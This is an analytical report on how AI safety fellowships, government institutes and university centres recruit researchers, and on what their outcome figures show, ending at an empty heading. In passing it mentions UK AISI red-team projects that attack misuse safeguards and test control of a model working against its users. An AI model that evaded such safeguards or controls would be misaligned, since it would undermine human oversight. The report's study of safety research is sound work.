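Anthropic's early 2026 posting names six fellows from three projects but doesn't give an earlier program, degree or employer for any of them, so none can be classified by background from the posting alone. Six would also be too few to generalize from. If three turned out to have been in MATS, the share among all fellows could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

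A larger sample would still have gaps. Suppose someone looked up 40 fellows and found that 12 had been in MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR or a similar program, 18 had come straight from a doctorate or industry, and 10 had biographies with too little detail to classify. The share with earlier training would be 30% if none of the 10 had any and 55% if they all did. Leaving the 10 out would give 40%, which assumes that they had earlier training at the same rate as the other 30.

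The dates need checking as well, because a fellow who joined MATS after leaving Anthropic would be evidence of a different connection. People may also leave a short course off their biography, particularly if they have gone back to an ordinary engineering job, which would make the older programs look less important than they were.

Finding fellows through their published papers adds another bias. Anthropic says more than 65% of its fellows have published work from the program, so this method would miss up to about a third of them. Newcomers might be overrepresented among those missed if earlier research training makes it easier to finish a paper in four months.

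The result would also need a comparison. If 40% of Anthropic's fellows had been through an earlier program, that would look like heavy dependence compared with 20% at MATS, but relative openness compared with 70%. MATS's records can't provide a reliable figure because of the error in its summer 2026 application form.

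## Government safety institutes

The British, American and Canadian governments each have an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, but none of the three appears to run a regular fellowship of its own. The closest equivalent is UK AISI's six-month research assistant job. UK AISI staff also mentor newcomers in MATS and LASR Labs, but applicants must first be admitted to those programs, which are EA-founded. Britain and Canada also fund research by people who may have no connection with effective altruism, but the money goes mainly to established researchers.

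### Getting a job at UK AISI

UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website has sections for grants and careers but none for fellowships. In October 2026, its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed eight openings, none of them fellowships.

The ordinary hiring process has no formal link to the older pipelines. According to UK AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leadership. The institute recruits on merit through open competition, as the civil service generally does. A MATS fellow who has worked with a team for three months should therefore still have to compete for a vacancy there, but would have a considerable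 advantage.

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. For other jobs, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship. Some jobs also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A machine-learning researcher in Brazil could therefore qualify for a visa but be ineligible for jobs that need vetting.

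The research assistant job is the institute's nearest equivalent to a fellowship. UK AISI's *Research Assistant* describes a six-month contract in London on the team that studies how AI systems influence people's attitudes and behavior, and lists a deadline of June 1, 2026. The assistant helps research scientists design and run experiments, including large randomized trials, and may co-author the resulting papers. UK AISI thought the job would particularly suit people who had just finished a master's degree or were early in a doctorate.

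This job meets the basic definition of a fellowship, but it is a vacancy on one team rather than a program with a cohort, and the institute doesn't seem to offer it regularly.

UK AISI had advertised a similar post before, the *Research Assistant Residency in Human Influence*, with a deadline of September 8, almost certainly in 2025. Applicants then had to meet the civil service's nationality rules, and the required experience included testing AI systems and other AI safety projects. In 2026 the institute was willing to consider any nationality and listed safety experience as desirable rather than required. Both changes made the job easier for outsiders to get.

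It also suits people whom MATS might overlook. The team wanted someone who had run experiments on human subjects and knew advanced statistics, and it welcomed psychologists and cognitive scientists. A psychology graduate with those skills could have scored poorly under the formula for MATS's empirical track.

### Mentoring inside MATS, LASR Labs and GovAI

A newcomer can work with UK AISI in at least four ways, and in three of them another organization runs the program.

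| Route | Who runs admissions | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant, 2026 | UK AISI | 6 months | £65,000–£75,000 a year |
| UK AISI streams at MATS | MATS, with the mentors | 10–12 weeks, plus optional extension | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel (winter 2027) |
| LASR Labs | LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £11,000 in total, plus food, office space and travel |
| GovAI Applied Track | GovAI | 3 months | £12,000 in total, plus weekday lunches and travel support |

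MATS lists at least nine UK AISI researchers as mentors, in four streams. Six of them share the stream described in MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Fellows choose from projects that fit the institute's current priorities, such as building automated attacks on safeguards against misuse or testing ways to control a model that may be working against its users. They can also suggest their own projects, but the team doesn't promise to accept them. Fellows meet their mentors about once a week.

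The other three mentors, all fairly senior, have their own streams. Alan Cooney, the institute's head of autonomous systems and control, requires Python experience and an existing interest in AI safety, and treats earlier research on any topic as a bonus (MATS, *Alan Cooney*). Cozmin Ududec, whom MATS lists as the institute's head of science of evaluation, studies how to predict when models will gain dangerous abilities. Jacob Merizian, a workstream lead at UK AISI, offers fellows more than two hours of individual meetings a week and proposes research on how groups of AI agents behave when their goals conflict (MATS, *Jacob Merizian*).

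MATS screens applicants first, so UK AISI's mentors can choose only from those who remain. Anyone MATS rejects has no separate way to apply to the institute's streams, so in practice the streams are a MATS route with government mentors.

UK AISI staff may have less say in who joins LASR Labs. According to LASR Labs, Robert Kirk, who also mentors in the red-team stream, was one of six supervisors for its winter 2026 round. LASR Labs chooses participants through a skills assessment and an interview, in which supervisors may take part. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects, and only then does LASR Labs put them into teams based on their preferences.

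All projects at LASR Labs aim to reduce existential risk. UK AISI's own work is broader and has also covered fraud and other crime. A researcher mainly interested in AI-assisted fraud would fit some of the institute's work but would be a poor match for LASR Labs.

UK AISI also offers work to fellows at GovAI, a research organization that began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had close ties to effective altruism. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people who want to help govern AI in jobs that aren't mainly research. UK AISI was one of the outside organizations that submitted projects for summer 2026. Past projects on the track included writing policy memos, organizing events and building internal software, but GovAI doesn't say which, if any, came from UK AISI.

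GovAI selects these fellows itself. Applicants send a written application, and some then take a 20-minute automated reasoning test. Those who do well complete a paid work test, followed by an interview and reference checks. This route is useful for event organizers and policy writers, who would have little chance in the red-team stream, but it depends on an organization from the older network.

### How some UK AISI staff entered the field

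Some of UK AISI's mentors came through the same programs they now mentor for, according to their biographies. Asa Cooper Stickland was a MATS fellow under Owain Evans and has since mentored for MATS, Pivotal and SPAR. Giorgi Giglemiani did research at LASR Labs. Alexandra Souly interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center at UC Berkeley, and had also worked as a software engineer at Microsoft. Xander Davies, who leads the red-teaming group, founded a student AI safety team at Harvard.

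Alumni of the older programs have reached senior positions too. Joseph Bloom, the institute's head of model transparency, was a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda and later mentored at LASR Labs, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Jay Bailey, another MATS alumnus, moved in the other direction, from testing frontier models at UK AISI to working at Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs.

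The evidence for Astra is less detailed. Constellation lists UK AISI and its American counterpart among the employers of people from Astra's first cohort, but doesn't name the people or say how many worked at each.

These examples don't show what share of staff are former fellows. They come mostly from people who chose to mentor at MATS or whom MATS featured in its publicity, and former fellows are probably more likely than their colleagues to do either. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so nine mentors can't represent the whole institute even if their biographies are complete. Several of the nine biographies mention no earlier safety program. Merizian, for instance, had worked on high-performance computing and on training language models.

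UK AISI might also have hired some of them without a fellowship. Cooper Stickland, for instance, had a doctorate from Edinburgh and had done a postdoc with Sam Bowman at New York University. A fellowship probably matters more for someone who goes from an ordinary software job to MATS and then to the institute.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays outside researchers, and its grants are the best evidence that it reaches people beyond the older pipelines. The institute offered money for research on the systems and infrastructure in which AI operates, according to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on problems such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, the UK government announced. The much larger Alignment Project followed in July 2025.

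The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute and its partners shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, for a total of £27 million. They accepted at most 7.5% of applications, close to the MATS acceptance rate in summer 2026.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The project could also offer computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

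Applications came from many institutions, with an average of fewer than two from each. The funded projects draw on mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. One team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Neither team's work resembles a typical MATS project, and a senior economist is unlikely to have needed a safety fellowship to apply.

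The number of institutions doesn't show how many applicants were new to AI safety, because a professor with no earlier interest in the field counts the same as a long-standing safety researcher at a university. UK AISI chose to feature these teams to illustrate the project's range, so they may be more varied than the other grantees.

The selection process also looks different from that of the older programs. The institute first assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability. It then helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The steps it has described don't include assessing applicants' general views on AI risk.

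The older safety community has some influence. UK AISI names seven expert advisers who guide the project's direction. One is Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, which set up Constellation. Five are professors or other senior academics, including the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter, and one is at Google DeepMind.

Companies and philanthropies provide much of the support:

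- **AI and technology companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- **Philanthropic and nonprofit funders:** Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- **Investors:** the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures

Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia take part in the Alignment Project, but it isn't purely governmental, since OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Coefficient Giving isn't among the named backers, though the range of applicants is better evidence than the source of the money that the project is independent of the effective altruist pipelines.

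### Why a grant is different from a fellowship

Applicants to the Alignment Project already needed much of what a fellowship is meant to give a newcomer. Shortlisted teams had to submit a detailed plan and budget and explain how their research would help, and reviewers judged whether the team could carry out the plan. A recent graduate with a good idea but no published work or institution would have struggled to pass this review. The smallest grant, £50,000, was more than four times the total stipend at LASR Labs.

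Grants can still create jobs for newcomers. A professor with a £450,000 grant might hire two doctoral students who have never heard of MATS, and they would enter AI safety through an ordinary university vacancy. UK AISI hasn't published how many such jobs the 60 projects created or how the teams filled them.

Grants to new institutions may also fund jobs for people from older programs such as MATS. One featured grantee is LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI systems that are safe by design. LawZero has hired MATS alumni and was among the research groups that MATS offered to its summer 2026 fellows.

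Applications are closed for now. When UK AISI announced the first awards, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later stated that the institute was unlikely to run a similar program that year but expected to offer more academic grants.

### The American center

The American counterpart of UK AISI, housed in the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

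The center has no known fellowship for newcomers to AI safety. As of September 30, 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Employees must be US citizens, a stricter rule than UK AISI's for technical staff.

One of the center's teams, which measures how well AI systems work in real settings, takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program. This long-standing program places researchers in federal laboratories and takes applications in February and August. It is the closest thing the center has to a fellowship, though most associates already have a doctorate and it isn't clear how many the center has taken. The program is run by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and have no visible link to effective altruism.

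The center was recruiting more actively a year ago. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited people to register for federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations through nonprofits. The center sought software engineers, biologists, cybersecurity specialists and measurement experts. For at least one technical job, NIST used a direct-hire authority, which lets an agency fill posts faster when it has a severe shortage of candidates.

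These routes draw on professions that have little to do with MATS. For example, according to *Jason Liang*, a biography from the think tank Institute for Progress, Liang studied computer science and mathematics at MIT, worked as a product manager at Scale AI and held a technology policy fellowship in the House of Representatives before joining the center. The center has recruited from both kinds of background, since Constellation also lists it as an employer of Astra alumni. Princeton University has also advertised policy fellowships with the center's predecessor as one possible placement.

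### Canada's institute and CIFAR

Canada pays for research on AI safety mainly through CIFAR, a research organization based in Toronto. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the government gave CIFAR 27 million Canadian dollars to run an independent program for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the program spent $2.4 million on 12 projects, whose subjects ranged from disinformation and companion chatbots to the reliability of leading models.

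This is a grant program, and neither CIFAR nor the institute appears to run a safety fellowship. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten projects, each with $100,000 for a year and room for up to two postdoctoral researchers. That makes at most 20 junior positions, all for people with doctorates. Universities would normally fill them through their own recruitment.

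CIFAR also held a three-day school in Toronto in June 2026 that combined technical training with applied safety. CIFAR charged $250 but paid for travel within Canada and arranged lodging. Three days is too short for a research project but may be enough to learn about a field and meet possible supervisors.

Canada's route looks more separate from effective altruism than Britain's mentoring arrangements do. University researchers lead the program, and its projects cover many subjects outside catastrophic risk. But CIFAR works with UK AISI. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), CIFAR put $1 million into the Alignment Project, where four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each.

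Australia's AI Safety Institute backs the Alignment Project too, and it has no known fellowship of its own either.

### A government fellowship outside AI safety

Britain has shown it can host a fellowship for AI specialists without the effective altruist pipelines. In July 2025 the government announced the Open-Source AI Fellowship, a year-long program in which engineers build tools for public services. Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to pay for it. The fellows were to start in January 2026 in the Incubator for AI, a team in the same department as UK AISI.

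The UK government's *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech* describes possible projects such as translating sensitive documents, speeding up planning decisions and building assistants that work offline during a power cut. The projects use open models, including Meta's Llama, that the government can run on its own computers. The Alan Turing Institute asked for experience in developing specialized models and building secure systems in its *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025*.

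This program looks independent by the first of the five checks, because the Turing Institute issued the call, the fellows work inside a government department, and nothing suggests that an EA-founded program takes part. But it isn't a safety fellowship. A secure translation tool may prevent leaks of classified information, but building one involves little research into whether advanced AI systems will behave as intended. The program may be a good alternative to MATS for an engineer who wants to join the civil service, but not for someone who wants to study deceptive models.

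### Dependence, or one supplier among several

The case that UK AISI depends on the older pipelines rests mostly on how it recruits junior researchers. It has no regular program of its own for them, but at least nine of its researchers mentor at MATS and others supervise at LASR Labs. Former fellows now hold senior jobs at the institute and can point newcomers toward the route they took. Fellows in the red-team stream also spend three months working on the institute's own priorities, which lets it assess them as potential hires.

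MATS may be only one of UK AISI's sources of staff. The institute advertises jobs publicly, and its technical staff include senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The research assistant job shows that it can also recruit a beginner directly. It may work with MATS for convenience, because MATS handles the applications, housing and day-to-day support that a government department would otherwise have to organize.

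Both descriptions could be accurate. For example, the institute might hire 40 technical staff in a year, 10 of them junior. If 6 of the 10 junior hires and 2 of the 30 senior hires had been through MATS or a similar program, the older pipelines would account for 20% of all hires but 60% of junior hires.

The figures aren't public, but the known routes suggest a similar pattern, with junior applicants more dependent on EA-founded programs. A senior engineer or an established professor can reach UK AISI without going through one. A beginner in technical safety has fewer options, especially when no research assistant jobs are open. In October 2026, the institute's job board listed nothing specifically for beginners. It had four general invitations to express interest, three openings for leads or senior engineers, and one for a research engineer or scientist on the alignment red team.

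## University centers

AI safety programs that carry a university's name take three forms. The university's own researchers may run the program, as at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where academics choose the interns. An independent organization may run it in a university town, as ERA does in Cambridge, where ERA's staff choose the fellows. Or a foundation may pay for a doctoral or postdoctoral place at an ordinary university, as the Future of Life Institute has done since 2021, in which case the fellow needs both the foundation's money and the university's agreement. CHAI and ERA have both relied on a funder with roots in effective altruism. A doctoral center at the University of York, which grew out of safety engineering, has no evident tie to the movement.

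### Stanford's part in SERI MATS

MATS took its original name from a Stanford initiative, SERI, whose origins were partly academic and partly effective altruist. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), two professors led SERI. Stephen Luby was an epidemiologist who had worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Paul Edwards had studied climate change for 30 years and, before that, the role of computers in nuclear war. They began teaching a course on human extinction in 2019, and the interest in it surprised them. Luby recalled that someone from effective altruism then contacted them, as did Open Philanthropy.

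SERI opened in May 2020 as an alliance between three academic groups at Stanford and the local effective altruism community. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student effective altruism group, helped design it. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects at $7,500 each. It later recommended another $1.5 million for Luby and Edwards's work with students, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021), a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants. The professors appear from their careers to have no background in effective altruism, but the movement's students and best-known funder took part from the beginning.

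MATS had little to do with the Stanford campus. Open Philanthropy wanted its second cohort to meet the alignment researchers in Berkeley. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) also had its own summer fellowship, which was open only to Stanford students in 2025. According to SERI's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, mentors could be faculty members, postdoctoral researchers or people from industry. In the campus program's first year, applicants proposed projects on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. Classifying the two programs by the name "Stanford" would therefore group an undergraduate studying climate risk with a full-time alignment researcher in Berkeley.

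### The internship at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched CHAI in 2016 with professors from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. It is part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory. Its founders were established academics, so, unlike MATS, it is not an EA-founded pipeline.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley might not have opened without money linked to the effective altruist movement. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016), Stuart Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and would not have planned to announce such a center without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years. That averages $1.1 million a year, or 56% to 74% of what Russell thought the center could spend in its first year.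 A 2021 renewal added almost $12 million over five years, partly for training students (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley*, 2021). CHAI did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, according to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023).

The CHAI internship lasts 12 to 16 weeks, accepts international applicants, and pays $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month for remote work. The fullest account of how CHAI chooses interns is an EA Forum post, *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* (2023). Applicants sent a résumé, an academic transcript, and either a cover letter or a research proposal. CHAI assessed their grades, motivation, research potential, experience and programming ability. Those who passed this review took an online programming test, and mentors then interviewed the applicants who interested them. Applicants with offers from several mentors could choose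 between them.

The center's own researchers therefore decide who gets in, so CHAI passes the operator check. Its selection process is more like that of MATS than one might expect from a university center, since both use coding tests and let mentors choose. CHAI also wanted people who hoped to move into technical AI safety. The main academic requirement it adds is a transcript, and it did not require a professor's reference in 2023.

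Interns usually work with a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, so someone who applies because of Russell may see little of him. CHAI lists ten mentors, some with interests far from those of Anthropic's researchers at MATS. Two work on machine learning for health care, and Jonathan Stray studies how search engines and social media feeds affect polarization. One of the ten, Karim Abdel Sadek, was an ERA fellow in 2024. The mentors' profiles mostly cover research interests and include little about their careers, so others may have similar ties.

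Less is known about who applies for CHAI's internship. Effective altruism's opportunities board listed the 2023 round and, in *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, the round that closed on October 5, 2025. A Berkeley student could just as easily hear about the internship from a lecturer. It is unclear whether CHAI is taking interns for 2027.

### ERA and the Cambridge name

Nandini Shiralkar founded ERA's fellowship in 2021 while studying engineering at Cambridge, according to ERA. The program left its Cambridge parent organization at the end of 2022, and the parent became an ordinary student group. When ERA announced the change on the EA Forum, a commenter said they would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. Shiralkar's team wanted to be free to run programs elsewhere, but it kept "Cambridge" in the name of the 2023 fellowship. The program is now called the Cambridge ERA:AI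 Fellowship.

ERA's link with the university goes beyond its name. When ERA explained its decision to concentrate on AI, it mentioned close partnerships with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research center, and with David Krueger's AI safety lab in the engineering department. A page on a university website, C2D3's *ERA*, also featured the summer 2026 fellowship. A student who found it there could reasonably have assumed that the university ran it.

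The money and administration for the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) program in 2023 came from outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £661,720, which Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) lists under growing and empowering the effective altruism community. Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in the movement, was ERA's fiscal sponsor that year, providing its legal home. Open Philanthropy's support later grew to £1.88 million for two fellowships and a conference, according to *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* (2025).

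For the cohort that starts on January 18, 2027, ERA planned to take 30 to 35 people for ten weeks and pay each £10,000. Applications closed in September. The form took about two hours and was mostly short essay questions, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. ERA interviewed roughly the top fifth of applicants, then interviewed the best of them again and contacted their referees. The only formal requirement was to be at least 18.

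ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility" as the quality that matters most, which means showing how you reached a conclusion and how unsure you are. Both phrases are common in effective altruist writing. Someone who has read a lot of it may recognize what the essay questions are meant to test, though a careful scientist could answer them well without having seen the terms.

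ERA admits fellows before finding them mentors, so outside mentors have much less control over admission than at MATS or CHAI. ERA's staff have more control than its mentors. ERA (2023) wrote on the EA Forum that its research managers shaped that year's application process and played a central part in hiring fellows. Two of the AI fellowship's seven current research managers are former ERA fellows, one of whom was also a MATS fellow. Their colleagues include a former astrophysicist and a nuclear safeguards specialist who worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

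ERA has a clear EA lineage, but it admits many people with no recorded connection to the movement. ERA's *Our Fellows* has short biographies of 28 people from the 2024 cohort, at least 17 of them students at the time. Only two mention an effective altruism group. Another five mention a student AI safety group or an earlier safety training program, making a quarter in total. Short biographies leave things out, so the true share may be higher.

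### Foundation money at an ordinary university

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies, funds doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who work on what it calls AI existential safety. The fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

The doctoral award lasts five years. At universities in the United States, Britain or Canada, it covers tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 for research costs, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. Postdoctoral applicants must find a mentor, typically a professor, who agrees in writing to supervise them if they win. They can work at a university in any country, according to Harvard University's *Future of Life Institute*.

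This route has no single operator, because the foundation decides whose research to fund and the university decides whom to admit or employ. The host professor may have no contact with effective altruism and may supervise the work simply because it is good computer science. But the institute shares the movement's concern about human extinction.

Some of these fellows also teach in the older programs. Usman Anwar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, held a Buterin fellowship and an earlier AI fellowship from Open Philanthropy, according to ERA's *2024 Mentors*. Anwar mentored for ERA in 2024 and has also been one of its research managers. A university staff page would list Anwar only as a doctoral student.

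The Future of Life Institute's doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships are both closed. The last doctoral deadline listed in *Technical PhD Fellowships* was November 21, 2025, and the postdoctoral deadline was January 5, 2026. Anyone planning to start in 2027 will need other funding unless the institute opens a new round.

### A doctoral center with roots in safety engineering

The University of York trains doctoral students at a center called SAINTS, short for Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, pays for it. The center's director, Ibrahim Habli, was research director of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which works on showing that robots and other autonomous systems are safe to use.

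Unlike most founders of safety fellowships, Habli argues in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* that engineers already have methods for dealing with safety and don't need to reinvent them for AI. The founders of MATS, for example, wanted people who would reason about alignment from first principles.

The center's first students started in the 2024–25 academic year. They come from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics, and can spend part of the doctorate working with an industrial partner, according to the University of York's *Safe AI PhD*. Nothing in Habli's career or the center's funding points to effective altruism, and no EA-founded program is visibly involved in running the center. This doesn't prove the center is independent, because individual supervisors or students may have EA ties.

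The university route has its own barriers. In 2025, York advertised a PhD place in law that came with £20,780 and was open only to people who qualified for British fee rates (University of York, *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2025). If that is the usual annual stipend, it works out at about £400 a week, compared with £1,000 at ERA, which also sponsors visas.

The number of students at SAINTS is unclear. A hypothetical intake of 20 a year would be a sixth of the 120 fellows MATS planned for summer 2026 alone. But if each of those 20 students spent four years on a doctorate, they would put in 80 years of work, compared with about 28 for the 120 MATS fellows during the main program, or roughly 70 including extensions. A doctoral center can therefore do a lot of research while bringing very few people into the field.

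Safe and Trusted AI, another British university center, has a *PhD programme* that also trains students in cohorts, with group projects and internships at industrial partners. But neither center is a close substitute for MATS. Someone at York might spend years on how to show that a delivery robot stays safe as its software changes. This is AI safety in an ordinary sense, but it may involve no work on models that deceive their users.

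### Grades, references and familiar supervisors

| | CHAI internship | ERA | Buterin doctoral fellowship | York doctoral center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits people | CHAI's researchers | ERA's staff | The foundation and a university | The university |
| Academic record | Transcript required | No formal requirement | Must have a doctoral place | Needed for doctoral admission |
| Supervisor | Usually a doctoral student or postdoc | Outside expert | University supervisor | University supervisor |
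| Length | 12–16 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 years | Several years |

Doctoral admissions usually depend on grades, research experience and references from professors, so they favor people who did well at university. A philosopher or lawyer with excellent marks and no programming experience might get into York but would fail CHAI's coding test. A self-taught engineer without a degree could apply to ERA, and might have a good chance after publishing careful research online, but few doctoral programs would consider the application.

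A student who ran a university's effective altruism group can also have top grades and a professor's strong support, so academic admission doesn't always favor outsiders to the movement. But the admissions committee has no particular reason to value the student group, and may never ask what the applicant thinks about catastrophic risk.

The separation is weaker once people start work, because university AI safety labs and the fellowships share supervisors. Three of the 28 ERA fellows in 2024 were also interns in Krueger's lab, ERA's partner in Cambridge. One of Krueger's doctoral students mentored for ERA in 2023. Alan Chan, then a doctoral student at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, mentored for ERA in both 2023 and 2024. Stephen Casper of MIT, who mentored for ERA in 2024, had earlier worked with CHAI.

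Ten of ERA's 16 mentors in 2024 were academics or doctoral students. They included two law professors and a retired American vice admiral who taught at the University of California, San Diego, so ERA was drawing on universities well beyond the AI safety field. Abdel Sadek moved in the other direction, from an ERA fellowship to choosing interns at Berkeley. An applicant whom ERA rejects can get a separate decision from a university but, because the field is so small, may still end up working for a former ERA mentor.

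## Where fellows go afterwards and what the outcome figures show

Most former fellows whose later jobs are known work in AI safety. Anthropic reports that more than a third of its fellows joined the company. MATS reports that 75% of its earlier alumni work in the field, and Astra reports over 80%. These figures don't show how many fellows would have found such jobs without a fellowship, because no program appears to have published a comparison with the applicants it rejected.

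### Anthropic's hires and papers

Anthropic's first known results, from December 2025, were that it had hired 40% of its first cohort full-time and that 80% had published their research as papers, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic counted offers instead of hires, saying that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. When it recruited for January 2027, Anthropic said that over 35% of past fellows had joined it to work full-time on AI safety and that over 65% of fellows had published work from the program.

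A company can truthfully report either the share of fellows who get job offers or the share who accept them. If 50 fellows finish, 20 get offers and 15 accept, those figures are 40% and 30%. The newest figure also counts only people who joined to work on safety, so it presumably leaves out a fellow who took a job making models faster.

The drop from 40% to 35% is too small to mean much. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people, so 40% was only four to six people. In a cohort of 15, one more hire would have made it 47% and one fewer 33%. The number hired has grown a lot, since 35% of 200 fellows is 70 people. The actual figure may be below 70, because the 35% refers to past cohorts and some of the 200 may still be in the program.

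The publication figure fell more, but the two figures measure slightly different things. In the early 2026 posting, over 80% of fellows had "produced papers," which could include drafts that never came out. The later phrase, "published work," excludes those drafts but could include software. Later fellows also had four months instead of six, and the most recent ones may still be writing.

In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, summarized in the unsigned analysis of the program's selection process, about 73% of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort had published something since MATS, compared with 36% of the 33 from summer 2025, who had only just finished. A program that grows quickly always has many recent fellows, so its publication rate can fall even if each cohort eventually does as well as the last.

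### Who was counted and who replied

MATS published its most detailed outcome figures in 2024, after surveying alumni of its first four programs. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those alumni, and MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment. That 78% includes about 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. Independent research often depends on short grants, which one respondent described as too stressful to try again.

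The missing replies matter even more. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 are known to have been working on alignment. If none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing so, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

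AI safety work can also be hard to define. Three alumni told MATS that they were working on capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third helped safety startups at a business incubator. The first two would be counted as successes for the field if the measure were employment at Anthropic, but if it were safety work, only the third might be.

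MATS now gives a single figure for all its older alumni. When it advertised the summer 2026 program on an academic mailing list, it said that 80% of those who had graduated before 2025 worked directly in AI safety or security. By August, it gave a figure of 75% for everyone who had graduated before 2026. If, for example, 300 people had graduated before 2025 and another 150 during that year, and the older group had stayed at 80%, the newer group would have been at 65%. Newer alumni may need more time to find jobs, jobs may have become harder to get, or some of the older group may have left the field. MATS gave no response rate or method with either figure, so one can't tell which explanation is right.

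Constellation says that over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, but it doesn't say how many people that is or how it collected the data. The cohort dates from winter 2023–24, so its members have also had much longer to find work than most of Anthropic's fellows.

| Figure | People counted | Result | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, December 2025 | First cohort, planned for 10–15 | 40% hired; 80% published | Exact size of the cohort |
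| Anthropic, early 2026 | Previous cohorts | Over 40% received offers; over 80% produced papers | How many accepted |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Past cohorts; more than 200 fellows in all | Over 35% joined; over 65% published | How many had finished |
| Astra | First cohort | Over 80% work full-time in AI safety | Size of the cohort and method |
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 alumni | 49% employed or interning in alignment; 29% independent | Replies from the other 54% |
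| MATS, August 2026 | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% work in AI safety or security | Method |

The table's figures for Anthropic and Astra are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's 35% covers jobs at one company, while Astra's 80% covers jobs anywhere in the field. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows to work on safety elsewhere, but gives no number.

### From fellow to mentor

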